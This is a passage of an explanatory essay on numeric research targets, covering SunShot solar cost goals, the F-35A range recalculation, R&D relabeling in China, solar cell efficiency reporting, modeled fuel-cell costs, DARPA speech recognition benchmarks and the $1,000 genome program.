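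A plant will operate for decades, so one bad year does not make it a bad investment. Cheap natural gas and a mild summer also helped lower the national value of solar from $48 the year before. But the value factor, which largely removes the effect of general price changes, has also fallen as solar has grown. More recent figures from California are worse. In the spring of 2026, solar plants there earned an average of −13 percent of the around-the-clock price, compared with +1.2 percent a year earlier, according to the data firm Modo Energy. This means that, on average, they had to pay the market to take their power. Spring is always the weakest season, and many plants keep running at negative prices because they receive other payments for each unit they produce.

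Market value also leaves out some benefits. If the goal is to burn less fuel, California's solar plants look much more successful. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Solar generation in CAISO surpassed natural gas* reports that gas-fired generation there was 60 percent lower in the first five months of 2026 than in the same months of 2024, and that battery capacity had also grown. SunShot's review estimated that the health and environmental benefits of solar power could be worth about 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than solar's national market value in 2024. But SunShot's stated aim was for solar to compete without subsidies, and a low market price makes that harder.

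Levelized cost can also make adding batteries to a solar plant look worse than leaving them out. Seel and colleagues found that adding batteries to a new solar plant in 2024 raised its levelized cost by $36 per megawatt-hour before tax credits. In California, a constant supply was worth $43 more than solar power, so batteries that closed most of that gap could have paid for themselves. An official with only a cost target would have seen the extra $36 and none of the benefit. Developers are adding batteries quickly anyway. The research group Ember estimates that in 2026 batteries could move 34 percent of the world's new daily solar output to hours without sun (reported in Sánchez Molina, 2026, *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says*).

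Concentrating solar plants can store heat and generate power after dark, but levelized cost does not measure the value of that ability. The U.S. Department of Energy cited an analysis in which such plants, with storage, were worth more than twice as much to a future California grid as photovoltaic panels without storage. Developers still switched some large projects from concentrating solar to panels, which had a lower levelized cost and were easier to build in small units.

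### The case for $0.25 per watt

In *Solar power needs a more ambitious cost target* (2016), the solar analysts Varun Sivaram and Shayle Kann proposed responding to solar's falling value with a much stricter cost target of $0.25 per watt by the middle of the century. They argued that existing technologies might not remain competitive as solar's share of the grid grew, and they urged the industry to invest in new ones.

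The plant-lifetime formula helps explain why the number has to be so low. At 6 percent interest and 1.8 kilowatt-hours per watt, a 30-year plant that earns California's 2024 value of 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour can cost at most about $0.45 per watt to build and still break even, assuming it costs nothing to operate. Large American plants cost $1.22 per watt of panel capacity that year. At $0.25 per watt, the capital cost would be 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which leaves some room for operating costs and a further fall in value.

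This proposal keeps the simplicity of a single number, and its distant deadline would give researchers time to develop new technologies. It also accounts for the falling value of solar from the start, whereas SunShot had a fixed price target. A program that stops when it reaches 6 cents would stop too early if solar power will be worth only 2 cents.

However, a lower cost target does not protect the qualities that the metric leaves out. A manufacturer trying to reach $0.25 would have an even stronger reason to thin the glass, and electricity from a plant that lasted 20 years instead of 30 would still cost 20 percent more than expected from the plant's cost per watt. Cheaper panels also cannot solve the problem of negative prices, because even a free plant earns nothing by selling its power in those hours. Storage or flexible demand would help, but neither brings a panel closer to $0.25.

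A target based on market value would depend partly on things solar researchers can't control. For example, the one-third fall in solar's value between 2023 and 2024 came partly from gas prices and the weather. The value factor avoids some of this problem, but it depends on how many solar plants other people build. Engineers can work directly on cost per watt, which may be why Sivaram and Kann tightened that metric instead of replacing it.

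### How much did SunShot neglect the grid?

SunShot worked on integration even though its target did not measure it. Its grid team tested advanced inverters, which convert a panel's output into the kind of current the grid uses, and helped Hawaii's main electric utility clear a backlog of customers waiting to connect. It also paid for better forecasts of solar output and helped federal regulators with a faster connection process for small plants. According to the program's halfway review, advanced inverters could roughly double the amount of small-scale solar that local networks could accept, from about 170 to 350 gigawatts.

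The review also described how solar power loses value as its share grows. In its example of a California grid with little flexibility, raising solar's share of demand from 10 to 20 percent increased the cost of each additional usable kilowatt-hour from 6 cents to almost 11. This implies that operators would waste roughly 45 percent of the additional power because the grid could not absorb it. In 2024, with solar at a 30 percent share, California actually wasted only 3.7 percent of its solar output, though that is an average for all plants. Most of the loss in value came from low midday prices. The U.S. Department of Energy warned that ignoring such questions of value could jeopardize SunShot's whole vision.

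Officials knew that their cost metric left out reliability and grid integration, and they funded work on both. In September 2017, after falling panel prices had met the cost goal, the Department of Energy turned toward grid reliability and storage. It announced up to $62 million for concentrating solar plants that could supply power on demand, and up to $20 million for power electronics that would help grid operators detect and respond to problems.

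It made sense to worry about cost first and integration later, because solar supplied only about 1.5 percent of American electricity in 2017, and at such a low share its power was still fairly valuable in most places. The change also had a political cause, since a new administration had taken office that January and the announcement described grid reliability as one of the Energy Secretary's own priorities. The change therefore does not necessarily show that the cost target had crowded out other work for six years.

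Waiting for problems to appear is riskier with durability than with system integration. Grid operators can see from hourly prices that solar power is losing value, so a program can respond before much damage is done. Weak glass may take years to crack, and by then developers have installed the same design in many other plants.

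## How can reported progress improve without the real thing improving?

A reported value depends on both the technology and how people measure it. They choose the test conditions and the specimen, decide how to categorize spending, and sometimes calculate a value because nobody can measure it yet. Changing any of these choices can raise the reported value while the technology stays the same. Some such changes are gaming, but many are public and defensible, so a funder has to work out how much of an improvement would remain under the old choices.

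### A new flight profile for the F-35A

Solar manufacturers can make the certification test easier to pass by declaring a lower load for their panels. The Pentagon similarly made the range requirement for the F-35 fighter easier to meet.

The F-35 comes in three versions. The F-35A uses ordinary runways, the F-35B can take off from short decks and land vertically, and the F-35C flies from aircraft carriers. Each has a required combat radius, the distance it can fly out with a full load of weapons and fuel and still get home. In 2002 the Pentagon set the F-35A's minimum at 590 nautical miles and the desired value at 690.

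The Department of Defense's December 2010 *Selected Acquisition Report*, a regular report to Congress, gave an expected radius of 584 nautical miles. The estimate had dropped by about 23 miles in a year, according to FlightGlobal. The engine had to divert more air to cool the aircraft's systems, which lowered the estimate by about 10 miles. A new estimate of fuel capacity lowered it by another 9, and the weight and drag of a targeting sensor lowered it by about 3.

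Engineers could raise the shut-off valves inside the tanks to make room for slightly more fuel, or fit new tanks into hollow spaces in the structure. FlightGlobal's source said officials were also debating whether to change the calculation. The calculation held back 5 percent of the fuel as a safety margin until the end of flight testing, and dropping that margin would have added about 39 miles to the result.

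On February 14, 2012, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers that approves military requirements, changed a different assumption. It allowed the calculation to use close to the ideal cruising altitude and airspeed, at which the aircraft burns less fuel. *Pentagon relaxes two F-35 performance targets* (Cox, 2012) cited a report in the trade publication Inside Defense that this would raise the estimate to 613 miles. The minimum stayed at 590 miles, so the F-35A went from 1 percent below its requirement to 4 percent above it without any change to the aircraft.

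The Department of Defense said the new altitude and airspeed came from testing. The council was also looking for requirements it could relax to save money with little or no effect on pilots. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, argued that the calculations for the other two versions already assumed efficient flight, so the change removed an inconsistency. These are decent arguments, and six miles would rarely matter in a war. But the Pentagon had chosen a minimum of 590 miles based on the old profile. If the new profile increases the radius by 5 percent, an equally demanding minimum would be about 619 miles, and the F-35A would still be 1 percent short.

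At the same meeting, the council lengthened the F-35B's required takeoff distance from 550 feet to 600. The department explained that the old distance assumed four aircraft launching together, which nobody planned to do any more. Outsiders could easily judge that decision because the requirement itself had changed. With the F-35A, someone comparing only the requirement and the estimate would have concluded that the aircraft had improved.

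The Department of Defense's later paperwork made this mistake even easier to make. The table gives the department's estimates of combat radius in nautical miles, along with the change it described in its report for December 2012.

| Version | Minimum | Estimate, December 2011 | Estimate, December 2012 | Change described in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35A | 590 | 584 | 603 | Up from 590 |
| F-35B | 450 | 469 | 455 | Up from 450 |
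| F-35C | 600 | 615 | 610 | Up from 600 |

The department attributed all three increases to test results without mentioning the new flight profile. Two of the three estimates had fallen since the previous December's report. The starting values in the last column are identical to the minimums, so perhaps someone innocently entered the minimums as placeholders when the program received a new official baseline in March 2012. Still, a member of Congress who read only the 2012 report would have concluded that range was improving in all three versions.

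### Office costs that became research

Governments often reward companies for spending on research and development (R&D), and a company can raise its reported R&D by relabeling other costs as R&D. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) used tax returns to estimate how much Chinese manufacturers did this.

Under China's InnoCom program, companies that qualify as high-tech enterprises pay 15 percent corporate income tax. The normal rate has been 25 percent since 2008. To qualify, a large company must spend at least 3 percent of its sales on R&D, a medium-sized one 4 percent and a small one 6 percent. It must also employ enough graduates, sell enough high-tech products and undergo a special audit.

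Suppose a large company has sales of 1,000 million yuan, taxable profit of 100 million and R&D spending of 28 million, or 2.8 percent of sales. If it reports another 2 million of R&D, it reaches the 3 percent threshold and saves about 10 million in tax. A company with the same sales and profit but R&D at 2 percent would have to report another 10 million to get the same saving, so it has much less incentive to do so.

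Without the tax cut, R&D shares would probably vary smoothly, with about as many large companies at 2.9 percent as at 3.1 percent. Chen and colleagues instead found many companies bunched at the thresholds. Spending exactly 3 percent has no special value for research, so the bunching shows that companies were responding to the rule. Chen and colleagues also checked companies that the tax cut did not affect before 2008, and concluded that the incentive had caused the bunching. They estimated that in 2011 the program raised R&D by 25 percent at large companies, 17 percent at medium-sized ones and 10 percent at small ones.

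Bunching does not show that anyone cheated, because the company in the example could spend 2 million yuan on real experiments and still end up much better off. To distinguish real from relabeled spending, Chen and colleagues needed a second measure that would change only if companies were relabeling.

Relabeling can be detected in Chinese companies' accounts because accounting rules there classify R&D as a kind of administrative expense. Suppose a company spends 28 million yuan on R&D and 52 million on other administration, then reports that its R&D has risen to 30 million. If it hired more scientists, its other administrative costs stay at 52 million, but if it relabeled office costs, they fall to 50 million. In the tax data, other administrative costs as a share of sales dropped sharply at the R&D thresholds, which is consistent with relabeling.

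Chen and colleagues looked for other tricks, such as shifting sales between years, and found no evidence of them. Inventing expenses would be hard because the tax authority keeps records of invoices between companies and their business partners.

The drop is visible in the data, but estimating total relabeling required a model in which companies choose between real research and relabeling. The best-fitting version implied that 24.2 percent of reported R&D was relabeled spending. This estimate is less certain than the drop because it comes from a model rather than audits of companies' accounts.

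So most of the reported research was real, and the program did increase it. The model also implied that doubling real R&D would raise a company's productivity by 9 percent. Chen and colleagues argue that relabeling makes Chinese research look less productive than it is, because economists who use the reported figures count some office costs as research.

Chen and colleagues found that a sharp threshold can work better than a smoother incentive, even though it seems to invite this kind of gaming. Every company that does some research can claim an ordinary tax credit, so the government has to spread its inspectors across all of them. With a threshold, it can concentrate them on the fewer companies that apply, which makes relabeling harder.

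A funder that sets pass marks for contract milestones could look for the same pattern. Many results just above the mark, and few just below, would show that teams were responding to the mark. But the funder would need enough teams to see the pattern, and a second measurement to tell whether the teams had worked harder or reclassified something.

### The best cell and the badly measured cell

A solar cell's efficiency is the fraction of the incoming light's power that it converts into electrical power. Researchers compete to report the highest value. In 2007, specialists in organic solar cells, which use carbon-based materials, complained that world records were "popping up almost every month" and warned of a dangerous tendency to outdo the last report, according to Innovations Report's *Leading Experts In Organic Solar Cells Say The Field Is Being Damaged*.

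The problem remained seven years later, when Zimmermann and colleagues (2014) published *Erroneous efficiency reports harm organic solar cell research*. *Characterization of tandem organic solar cells* (2015) surveyed papers on cells that stack two or more light-absorbing layers. Of the efficiencies published in these papers between January 2009 and September 2014, 96 percent came from measurements that did not follow the proper procedure.

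A reader could not tell which values to trust, so a ranking of the published results would have partly ranked measurement errors. The 96 percent figure does not mean that 96 percent of the values were too high, since some bad measurements presumably gave nearly the right answer. Stacked cells are also unusually hard to measure.

A solar cell's area is easy to get wrong, and underestimating it inflates the reported efficiency. Standard test light delivers 1 milliwatt per square millimeter, so a cell that measures 2 by 5 millimeters receives 10 milliwatts. If it produces 1 milliwatt, its efficiency is 10 percent. But if a strip 0.2 millimeters wide around the edge also collects light, the true area is 2.4 × 5.4 = 12.96 square millimeters, and the true efficiency is only 7.7 percent. The same strip would add less than 1 percent to the area of a cell 10 centimeters square, so this error affects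 tiny laboratory cells much more than commercial ones. Researchers can largely prevent it by covering the cell with an opaque mask that has an opening of known size.

Snaith (2012), in *The perils of solar cell efficiency measurements*, blamed invalid results on "ignorance and negligence" and wrote that a few simple precautions would greatly reduce them. If he is right, most of the researchers involved were not trying to deceive anyone. Competition could still inflate published efficiencies, because researchers have good reason to check their equipment after a disappointing value but may hurry to publish a record.

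Even with perfect measurements, a laboratory can exaggerate progress by reporting only its best cell. Suppose a manufacturing method produces cells whose efficiencies follow a bell curve with an average of 9 percent and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of 20 cells will have an efficiency of about 9.9 percent on average, and the best of 100 about 10.3 percent. A laboratory could report this as an improvement when all it had done was make more cells. The record cell really would be that efficient, and it would show what the material can do, but it would provide little evidence of what a factory could produce.

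Independent certification deals well with measurement errors. Specialized laboratories, such as the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) in the United States and the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems in Germany, measure solar cells made by others under controlled light and with a defined area. NREL's chart of record efficiencies accepts only values that a recognized laboratory has confirmed. The measurer has no stake in the result, and everyone uses the same procedure.

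Certification doesn't stop researchers from choosing which cell to send, though. For the same reason, a certified efficiency is a poor guide to how long the cell will last. A funder who wants to know whether a manufacturing method is improving should also ask for the average and spread of efficiency across all the cells in a batch.

### The cost of a fuel cell at a volume nobody produced

Sometimes a program needs a number for a product that does not exist yet. The Department of Energy (DOE) funds research on fuel cells, which combine hydrogen and oxygen to make electricity, and one of its main metrics for fuel cells in cars has been cost per kilowatt. Mass production would make fuel cells much cheaper, but when DOE began tracking the cost, no company was mass-producing them for cars.

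DOE therefore used a model. *Fuel Cell System Cost* (Spendelow and Marcinkoski, 2014) gives that year's official estimate as $55 per kilowatt, assuming that a manufacturer made 500,000 systems a year. It also gives an expected cost of $280 per kilowatt, at 20,000 systems a year, for the systems that companies planned to sell from about 2016. An 80-kilowatt system for a car would cost $4,400 at the first figure and $22,400 at the second. In a slide presentation, DOE (2015) counted just over 215 cars in its demonstration program.

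Besides differing in production volume, the $55 system combined the best components that researchers had demonstrated in laboratories, on the assumption that they would work together without losing performance and last long enough for a commercial product. The estimate also used the performance of a new system, before any wear. Spendelow and Marcinkoski gave a 90 percent range of $51 to $64, but this covered only uncertainty about inputs such as the price of a compressor, not the possibility that the parts would fail to work together.

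Experts could also change the estimate by revising an input. The first estimate for 2014 was $57. A technical team from a government and industry partnership thought the assumed power density was too low compared with the best existing systems, so analysts switched to experimental data from the manufacturer 3M, and the estimate fell to $55. The change was reasonable, but nobody had made a cheaper fuel cell in the meantime.

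Modeling the cost was still sensible. Companies will not build a large factory until fuel cells look cheap enough to sell, so a program that counted only current prices might show little progress for years, even if its research was going well. Holding the assumed production volume constant also separates the effect of better technology from the effect of bigger factories, which researchers cannot control. A modeled value is legitimate when its assumptions are reported with it and people compare it only with values based on the same assumptions.

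DOE did much to make such comparisons possible. In 2013 it raised its assumed platinum price from $1,100 to $1,500 an ounce, added a requirement for removing heat and corrected some efficiencies, then adjusted the earlier estimates to match.

| Year | Original estimate per kilowatt | Adjusted estimate per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $94 | $106 |
| 2009 | $61 | $69 |
| 2011 | $49 | $57 |
| 2012 | $47 | $55 |
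| 2013 | $55 | $55 |
| 2014 | $55 | $55 |

In the original series, fuel cells appear to become 17 percent more expensive in 2013. The adjusted series shows that the cost had stopped falling. Spendelow and Marcinkoski explained that the analyses had used essentially the same catalyst since 2009. An agency mainly interested in looking good would probably not have adopted stricter assumptions and then published results showing flat costs.

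Projected costs become misleading when people leave out the assumptions behind them. In a summary of its accomplishments, DOE stated that it had reduced the cost of automotive fuel cells by more than 80 percent, from $275 per kilowatt in 2002 to $49 in 2011, and added in parentheses "based on projections to high-volume manufacturing." That statement is accurate, and it compares one projection with another. But a politician who repeated it without the parentheses would give the impression that people could buy a fuel cell at that price, when nobody could.

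The Toyota Mirai, a commercial fuel-cell car, provides a check on the model. A later DOE record used it to estimate the cost of on-road fuel cells at $165 per kilowatt, at a production rate of 3,000 systems a year. Toyota used almost three times as much platinum-group metal per unit of cell area as the modeled design, and it made some plates from corrosion-resistant titanium instead of coated steel. Those two choices accounted for $45 to $50 per kilowatt. Toyota's cars had to last, so part of the cost gap probably reflects durability that the model assumed researchers could achieve more cheaply.

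The Advanced Propulsion Centre's *Behind the scenes*, a British commentary on fuel-cell targets, makes a related criticism, citing a 2017 American roadmap which acknowledged that DOE's low-cost systems "do not necessarily meet other system-level targets". Improving efficiency, for example, would raise their cost.

The gap between modeled and actual fuel-cell costs has persisted. *Fuel Cell System Cost* (Wilson, Kleen and Papageorgopoulos, 2017) reported modeled costs of $45 per kilowatt at 500,000 systems a year and $50 at 100,000. For heavy trucks, DOE has more recently modeled volumes of up to 100,000 a year and advised readers to understand its assumptions before comparing its estimates with systems in production. In a separate record, DOE put actual industrial capacity at fewer than 2,000 fuel-cell stacks a year, at about $120 per kilowatt. Publishing both modeled and actual figures lets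 Congress see how much of the promised saving still depends on factories that do not yet exist.

### How SunShot met its goal

When DOE declared SunShot's utility-scale goal met in September 2017, solar power really had become much cheaper. It was less clear how much of that drop SunShot had caused.

The evidence came from NREL's (2017) cost benchmark for the first quarter of that year. A large solar plant cost $1.03 per watt with fixed panels and $1.11 with panels that follow the sun. Both values are slightly above the $1 target, but they are in 2017 dollars. One dollar in 2010 was equivalent to about $1.12 in 2017, so both kinds of plant had met the target if DOE meant it in 2010 dollars.

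DOE based its declaration on the goal of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. NREL's benchmark, without subsidies, was 5.0 to 6.6 cents for fixed panels and 4.4 to 6.1 cents for tracking panels.

DOE also used the climate of Kansas City, Missouri, to represent the average American climate. Greentech Media's *DOE Officially Marks SunShot’s $1 per Watt Goal for Utility-Scale Solar* quotes Becca Jones-Albertus, then SunShot's acting deputy director, who said that reaching 6 cents there was more significant than reaching it somewhere sunnier. She was right, because officials could have declared success sooner if they had counted the federal tax credit or assumed Arizona's sunshine.

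SunShot's interim reports made its progress look a little greater than a proportional measure would have. Three years into the program, its director, Minh Le, told PV Tech that it was 60 percent of the way to its target and "going twice as fast as we need to" (*US government passes half way mark in solar cost-cutting programme*). The cost of large plants had fallen from $3.80 per watt in 2010 to less than $2, which was more than 60 percent of the distance to the $1 target. But that was a cut of about half, and the cost would have to fall by half again, so in proportional terms the program was slightly less than halfway there. Le warned that the first half was the easiest and the last dollar would be the hardest.

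The same way of counting made home solar systems look close to their target in 2017. Their electricity cost 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60 percent above the 10-cent target. But the NREL report measured progress from the much higher starting price, so it put them 86 percent of the way there, according to Power Magazine's *U.S. Utility-Scale PV Meets Subsidy-Free Price Target Three Years Early*.

The cost of large plants fell unusually fast in the final stretch. NREL's utility-scale benchmark dropped by 29 percent in a single year, which implies that a plant with fixed panels had cost about $1.45 per watt a year earlier. Over roughly the same period, the price of panels halved from 60 cents per watt to 30, according to a GTM Research analyst quoted by Greentech Media. Together, these figures from different sources suggest that cheaper panels accounted for about 70 percent of the fall. NREL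 attributed the drop in panel prices to an imbalance between global supply and demand, meaning that manufacturers had made more panels than they could sell at the old price.

The result depended heavily on events outside the program. Two American manufacturers had a pending request for a tariff on imported panels. DOE researchers estimated that the tariff could raise panel prices from about 35 cents per watt to 78, the cost of a large plant from about $1 per watt to $1.38, and the cost of its electricity by 2 to 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. With those increases, SunShot would no longer have met its target, even if the laboratories it funded had kept doing excellent work.

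Opinions differed on how much credit SunShot deserved. Ben Gallagher, a solar analyst at GTM Research, attributed the drastic fall in costs to "pure market forces", including the growth of manufacturing in China. He also thought SunShot had sped up the industry by sending signals that made investors and entrepreneurs more willing to take risks. Greentech Media suggested that DOE's loan program might have done more than SunShot, because it gave companies cheaper capital for the first very large American solar plants. DOE's *2020 Utility-Scale Solar Goal Achieved* (2017) made only the modest claim that the industry had cut its costs "with support from" the department's solar office.

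The oversupply is a better explanation for meeting the goal three years early than for the whole decline from about 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2011. Over the longer period, better cells and less wasteful ways of sawing silicon also made panels cheaper. Some of the knowledge behind these improvements came from public research, including work done long before SunShot.

SunShot's own effect should be easier to see in "soft" costs, such as permits and finding customers, because a glut of panels in Asia does little to reduce them. The record there is less impressive. In early 2017, soft costs made up 68 percent of the cost of a home system and 41 percent of the cost of a large plant. The total cost of a home system fell by only 6 percent that year, and the cost of acquiring customers had risen since the program began. This doesn't prove that the program failed, since soft costs might have been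 even higher without it. But it suggests that meeting the utility-scale target early was mostly not a result of SunShot's work on soft costs.

DOE was not deceiving anyone here. The announcement that declared the goal met also named low panel prices as the largest cause of the cost reductions, and buyers did get cheaper solar plants. But it would be a mistake to treat the met target as proof that the program had worked, for example when Congress decides whether to fund another one like it. Showing that the program worked requires an estimate of what solar power would have cost without SunShot, and neither the benchmark nor the analysts' opinions provide one.

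DOE's fuel-cell metric is better for judging research in this respect because it holds production volume and the price of platinum constant, so a glut of platinum would not count as progress. SunShot had promised affordable electricity, so it needed a market price, which is better for finding out whether people can buy cheap power. But a funder deciding which laboratories to support next would have learned more from a cost model that held panel prices fixed.

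## When have numeric research targets worked?

In the late 1980s DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, began judging its speech recognition teams by a common test. Every team received the same training recordings, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) scored their systems on recordings no team had heard. The teams couldn't choose their own test conditions or submit only their best specimen, as the solar laboratories could.

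DARPA had previously asked for much less. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered "patient money," which required no deliverables, and small "toy" demonstrations of their systems. A good demonstration is weak evidence of how a system will handle speech its builders did not choose. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the new method as a shift from grand claims about artificial intelligence to concrete learning problems.

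### Counting wrong words

The metric was the word error rate. Someone makes a careful transcript by hand, and a scoring program lines it up with the machine's output to find the smallest number of mistakes. Then

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript.

Suppose a caller says "please call me back before ten on Friday" and a speech recognizer transcribes it as "please do call me back before then Friday". The transcript inserts "do", substitutes "then" for "ten" and deletes "on". Three errors in eight spoken words give a word error rate of 37.5 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent because insertions count. If the caller says "yes" and the transcript reads "yes it is", the rate is 200 percent.

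The word error rate counts all three errors in the example equally, though only the loss of "ten" would make anyone call back too late. *Is AI at Human Parity Yet?*, an article published by the AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence, notes that people can do fine with a system that gets 15 percent of words wrong if those words don't matter to the task. So the word error rate is a proxy, but quite a close one, because it is hard to lower much on unfamiliar recordings without recognizing more of the words.

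### How far the error rate fell

DARPA made the tasks harder in stages, from a small vocabulary with a fixed grammar to newspaper text read aloud, then broadcast news, then telephone conversations. The best-known collection of conversations is Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. The table combines results from *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015), *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016), and *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022).

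| Year | Laboratory | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% |
| By 2022 | IBM | 4.3% |

The 1995 and 2004 tests used different recordings from the others, so the table shows the overall decline more reliably than any single step. Early systems were very poor, and Lippmann (1997) found in *Speech recognition by machines and humans* that they often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clearly recorded speech read aloud.

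People who ran the programs gave the common tests much of the credit. Mark Liberman, a linguist, and Charles Wayne, a former DARPA program manager, wrote a history of this research in 2020. The AAAI's summary credits aggressive quantitative objectives, strong multiyear funding and a common test that was easy to administer, along with growing data and computing power. *DARPA and Program Evaluation* (2010), a blog post by another former manager, describes the evaluations as community competitions at which funded teams had to present their results, which gave the losers a chance to learn what the winners had done. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the programs' reputation, but the fall in error is far too large for presentation to explain.

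DARPA's most explicit target was much less successful than its tests. Its EARS program, which began in 2002, aimed to cut the error rate on conversational speech to a fifth of its level within five years, according to Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*. That meant going from 25 to 30 percent down to 5 or 6 percent by about 2007. The winning system in 2004 still had an error rate of 15.2 percent, and Microsoft reached the target range about nine years after the deadline. In speech recognition, the metric and the hidden test seem to have helped most, and the target rather little.

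The test also became less reliable over time. Researchers kept using the recordings from 2000 for more than two decades, long after they had stopped being hidden. The paper that reported the 4.3 percent record acknowledged that the system's developers had tuned settings on the test set and that most of the speakers also appeared in the training data. When Faria and colleagues corrected the official transcripts and changed some scoring rules, the error rate for the same IBM output fell from 4.63 percent to 2.30 percent, so about half of the errors counted against the system had come from the transcripts and the scoring.

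This makes the famous claim of human parity hard to assess. Microsoft's researchers included the test recordings in a weekly batch for a commercial transcription service, whose professionals had an error rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for the machine. That 0.1-point difference is much smaller than the effect of correcting the transcripts. Researchers had also long cited a human error rate of 4 percent, which Xiong and colleagues traced to a "personal communication". An IBM team measured human error rates again and concluded in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that machines had not yet caught up, and were far behind on calls between friends and family.

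### The case for increasing errors

Hervé Bourlard's *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* (1995) argued that judging ideas by their error rate often suppressed innovation. Engineers had tuned the leading methods for years, so almost any sufficiently new approach would do worse at first, and researchers would drop it. One of his examples of worthwhile work had raised the error rate to 130 percent, which is higher than the rate for a system that outputs nothing. He repeated the argument in 1996, under the same title, with Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan.

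Neural networks are a good test of this objection. Researchers had tried them on speech since the 1980s, but an older kind of statistical model outperformed them after researchers improved how they trained it. "It all came down to performance," Dong Yu said in Microsoft's *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*, when asked why commercial products did not use neural networks.

In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) cut the error rate on a set of phone calls from 27.4 percent to 18.5 percent. By 2016 neural networks dominated the field, and Xiong and colleagues remarked that researchers had long known the basic structures. So Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan were right that the method that eventually won would look worse than the established one for years.

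It is less clear that the metric caused the delay, since a researcher in 1996 who ignored the error rate would still have been limited by the computers of the time. Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, attributes the progress of the 2010s partly to faster graphics processors and better learning algorithms. Even in 2005, training a neural network on thousands of hours of speech was a serious burden. Morgan, Zhu and colleagues (2005), in *Pushing the Envelope—Aside*, needed several shortcuts to make it practical to train four networks with about eight million adjustable values each.

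DARPA had also paid for some of the work that its metric discouraged. EARS had a separate "Novel Approaches" component, whose researchers included all three people who wrote the 1996 paper. They tested ideas on small tasks, such as recognizing spoken numbers, then tried the most promising ones on telephone conversations. In 2004, adding features from neural networks to an existing system reduced its error rate from 20.3 to 18.3 percent. Morgan and colleagues wrote that they were finally seeing on large tasks the improvements they had glimpsed on small ones eight years earlier.

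Once neural networks worked, a common test made it hard for skeptics to dismiss them. Andrew Gordon Wilson makes this case for ImageNet, a test of image recognition, in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023). He recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, and that minds began to change only after striking results on a benchmark everyone understood. In speech recognition, the error rate probably did delay neural networks, but by less than the 15 years between the 1996 paper and the 2011 result, and it then helped them spread quickly.

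The objection may be stronger where nobody sets aside money for unproven ideas. One researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* said DARPA had once funded "crazy" work that might be a breakthrough, and contrasted this with the "show me the metrics" approach under Anthony Tether, director from 2001. Koch and Peterson, quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), argue that when only record scores earn prestigious publications, improving proven methods is the safest choice. Church complained in *Emerging trends* (2017) that papers were reporting "better and better numbers, but less and less insight".

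### The $1,000 genome

In 2004 the National Human Genome Research Institute, part of NIH, started a program to cut the cost of sequencing a person's genome, first to $100,000 and then, in about ten years, to $1,000. The institute recorded the cost at the sequencing centers it funded.

| Date | Approximate cost per human genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million |
| October 2004 | $19 million |
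| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
| October 2008 | $340,000 |
| October 2015 | $1,200 |
| May 2022 | $500 |

The cost of sequencing a genome fell by 95 percent in the year to October 2008 because the centers had switched to a new generation of machines that other people had spent years developing. The end date is also debatable, because Illumina announced a $1,000 genome in January 2014 for customers who bought at least ten of its machines, while the institute's figures for that year were still around $4,000 or more. Either way, the cost had fallen several thousandfold in about a decade.

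The institute funded several sequencing methods. Some of its grantees read millions of short DNA fragments at once by detecting flashes of light. Others watched a single enzyme copy a long strand, or pulled DNA through a tiny pore and measured changes in an electric current. Illumina's machines, which did the most to lower the price, used technology from Solexa, a company that two Cambridge chemists had founded in 1998. The program was therefore not responsible for the whole decline, although it funded Illumina's competitors and gave them a clear numeric target.

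A $1,000 genome still left work to do. The institute's figures covered producing the data but not working out what it meant for a patient, and in 2010 the geneticist Elaine Mardis raised the prospect of a $1,000 genome with a $100,000 analysis. The sequence also had gaps, because low-cost sequencing machines read fragments of a few hundred letters or fewer, while some stretches of DNA repeat nearly the same sequence for thousands or even millions of letters. A computer cannot tell where a fragment belongs if it fits equally well in a hundred places.

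About 8 percent of the human genome remained missing or unreliable for this reason until 2022, when an international consortium published the first complete human sequence. The consortium relied on machines that used the single-enzyme and pore methods to read much longer strands. Neither method had become the cheapest, but the institute had supported early work on both. A funder that backed only the cheapest method would have done less to improve quality, which its metric did not measure.

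### Looking back at SunShot

People who praise SunShot in retrospect tend to emphasize its clarity and ambition. In Bloomberg's *What We Learned From the U.S.’s Bold Plan to Make Solar Cheaper* (2021), the analyst Nathaniel Bullard called its targets "clearly delineated" and hoped policymakers would bring the same ambition to the 2020s. Bullard had contributed to an official SunShot study, so he was not neutral, but Ben Gallagher of GTM Research also gave the program some credit for encouraging investors.

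Focus is a real benefit, but it doesn't guarantee success. The National Research Council credited even the unreachable 80-mpg goal with providing it.

SunShot's own results offer a better comparison, because the program set three targets for solar panel systems with the same deadline. Large plants reached their target of $1 per watt early. Commercial rooftop systems were still far above their $1.25 target at the deadline. Home systems cost about twice their $1.50 target, which Bullard's colleague Tara Narayanan called "a very poor show", even though prices had fallen by more than 60 percent.

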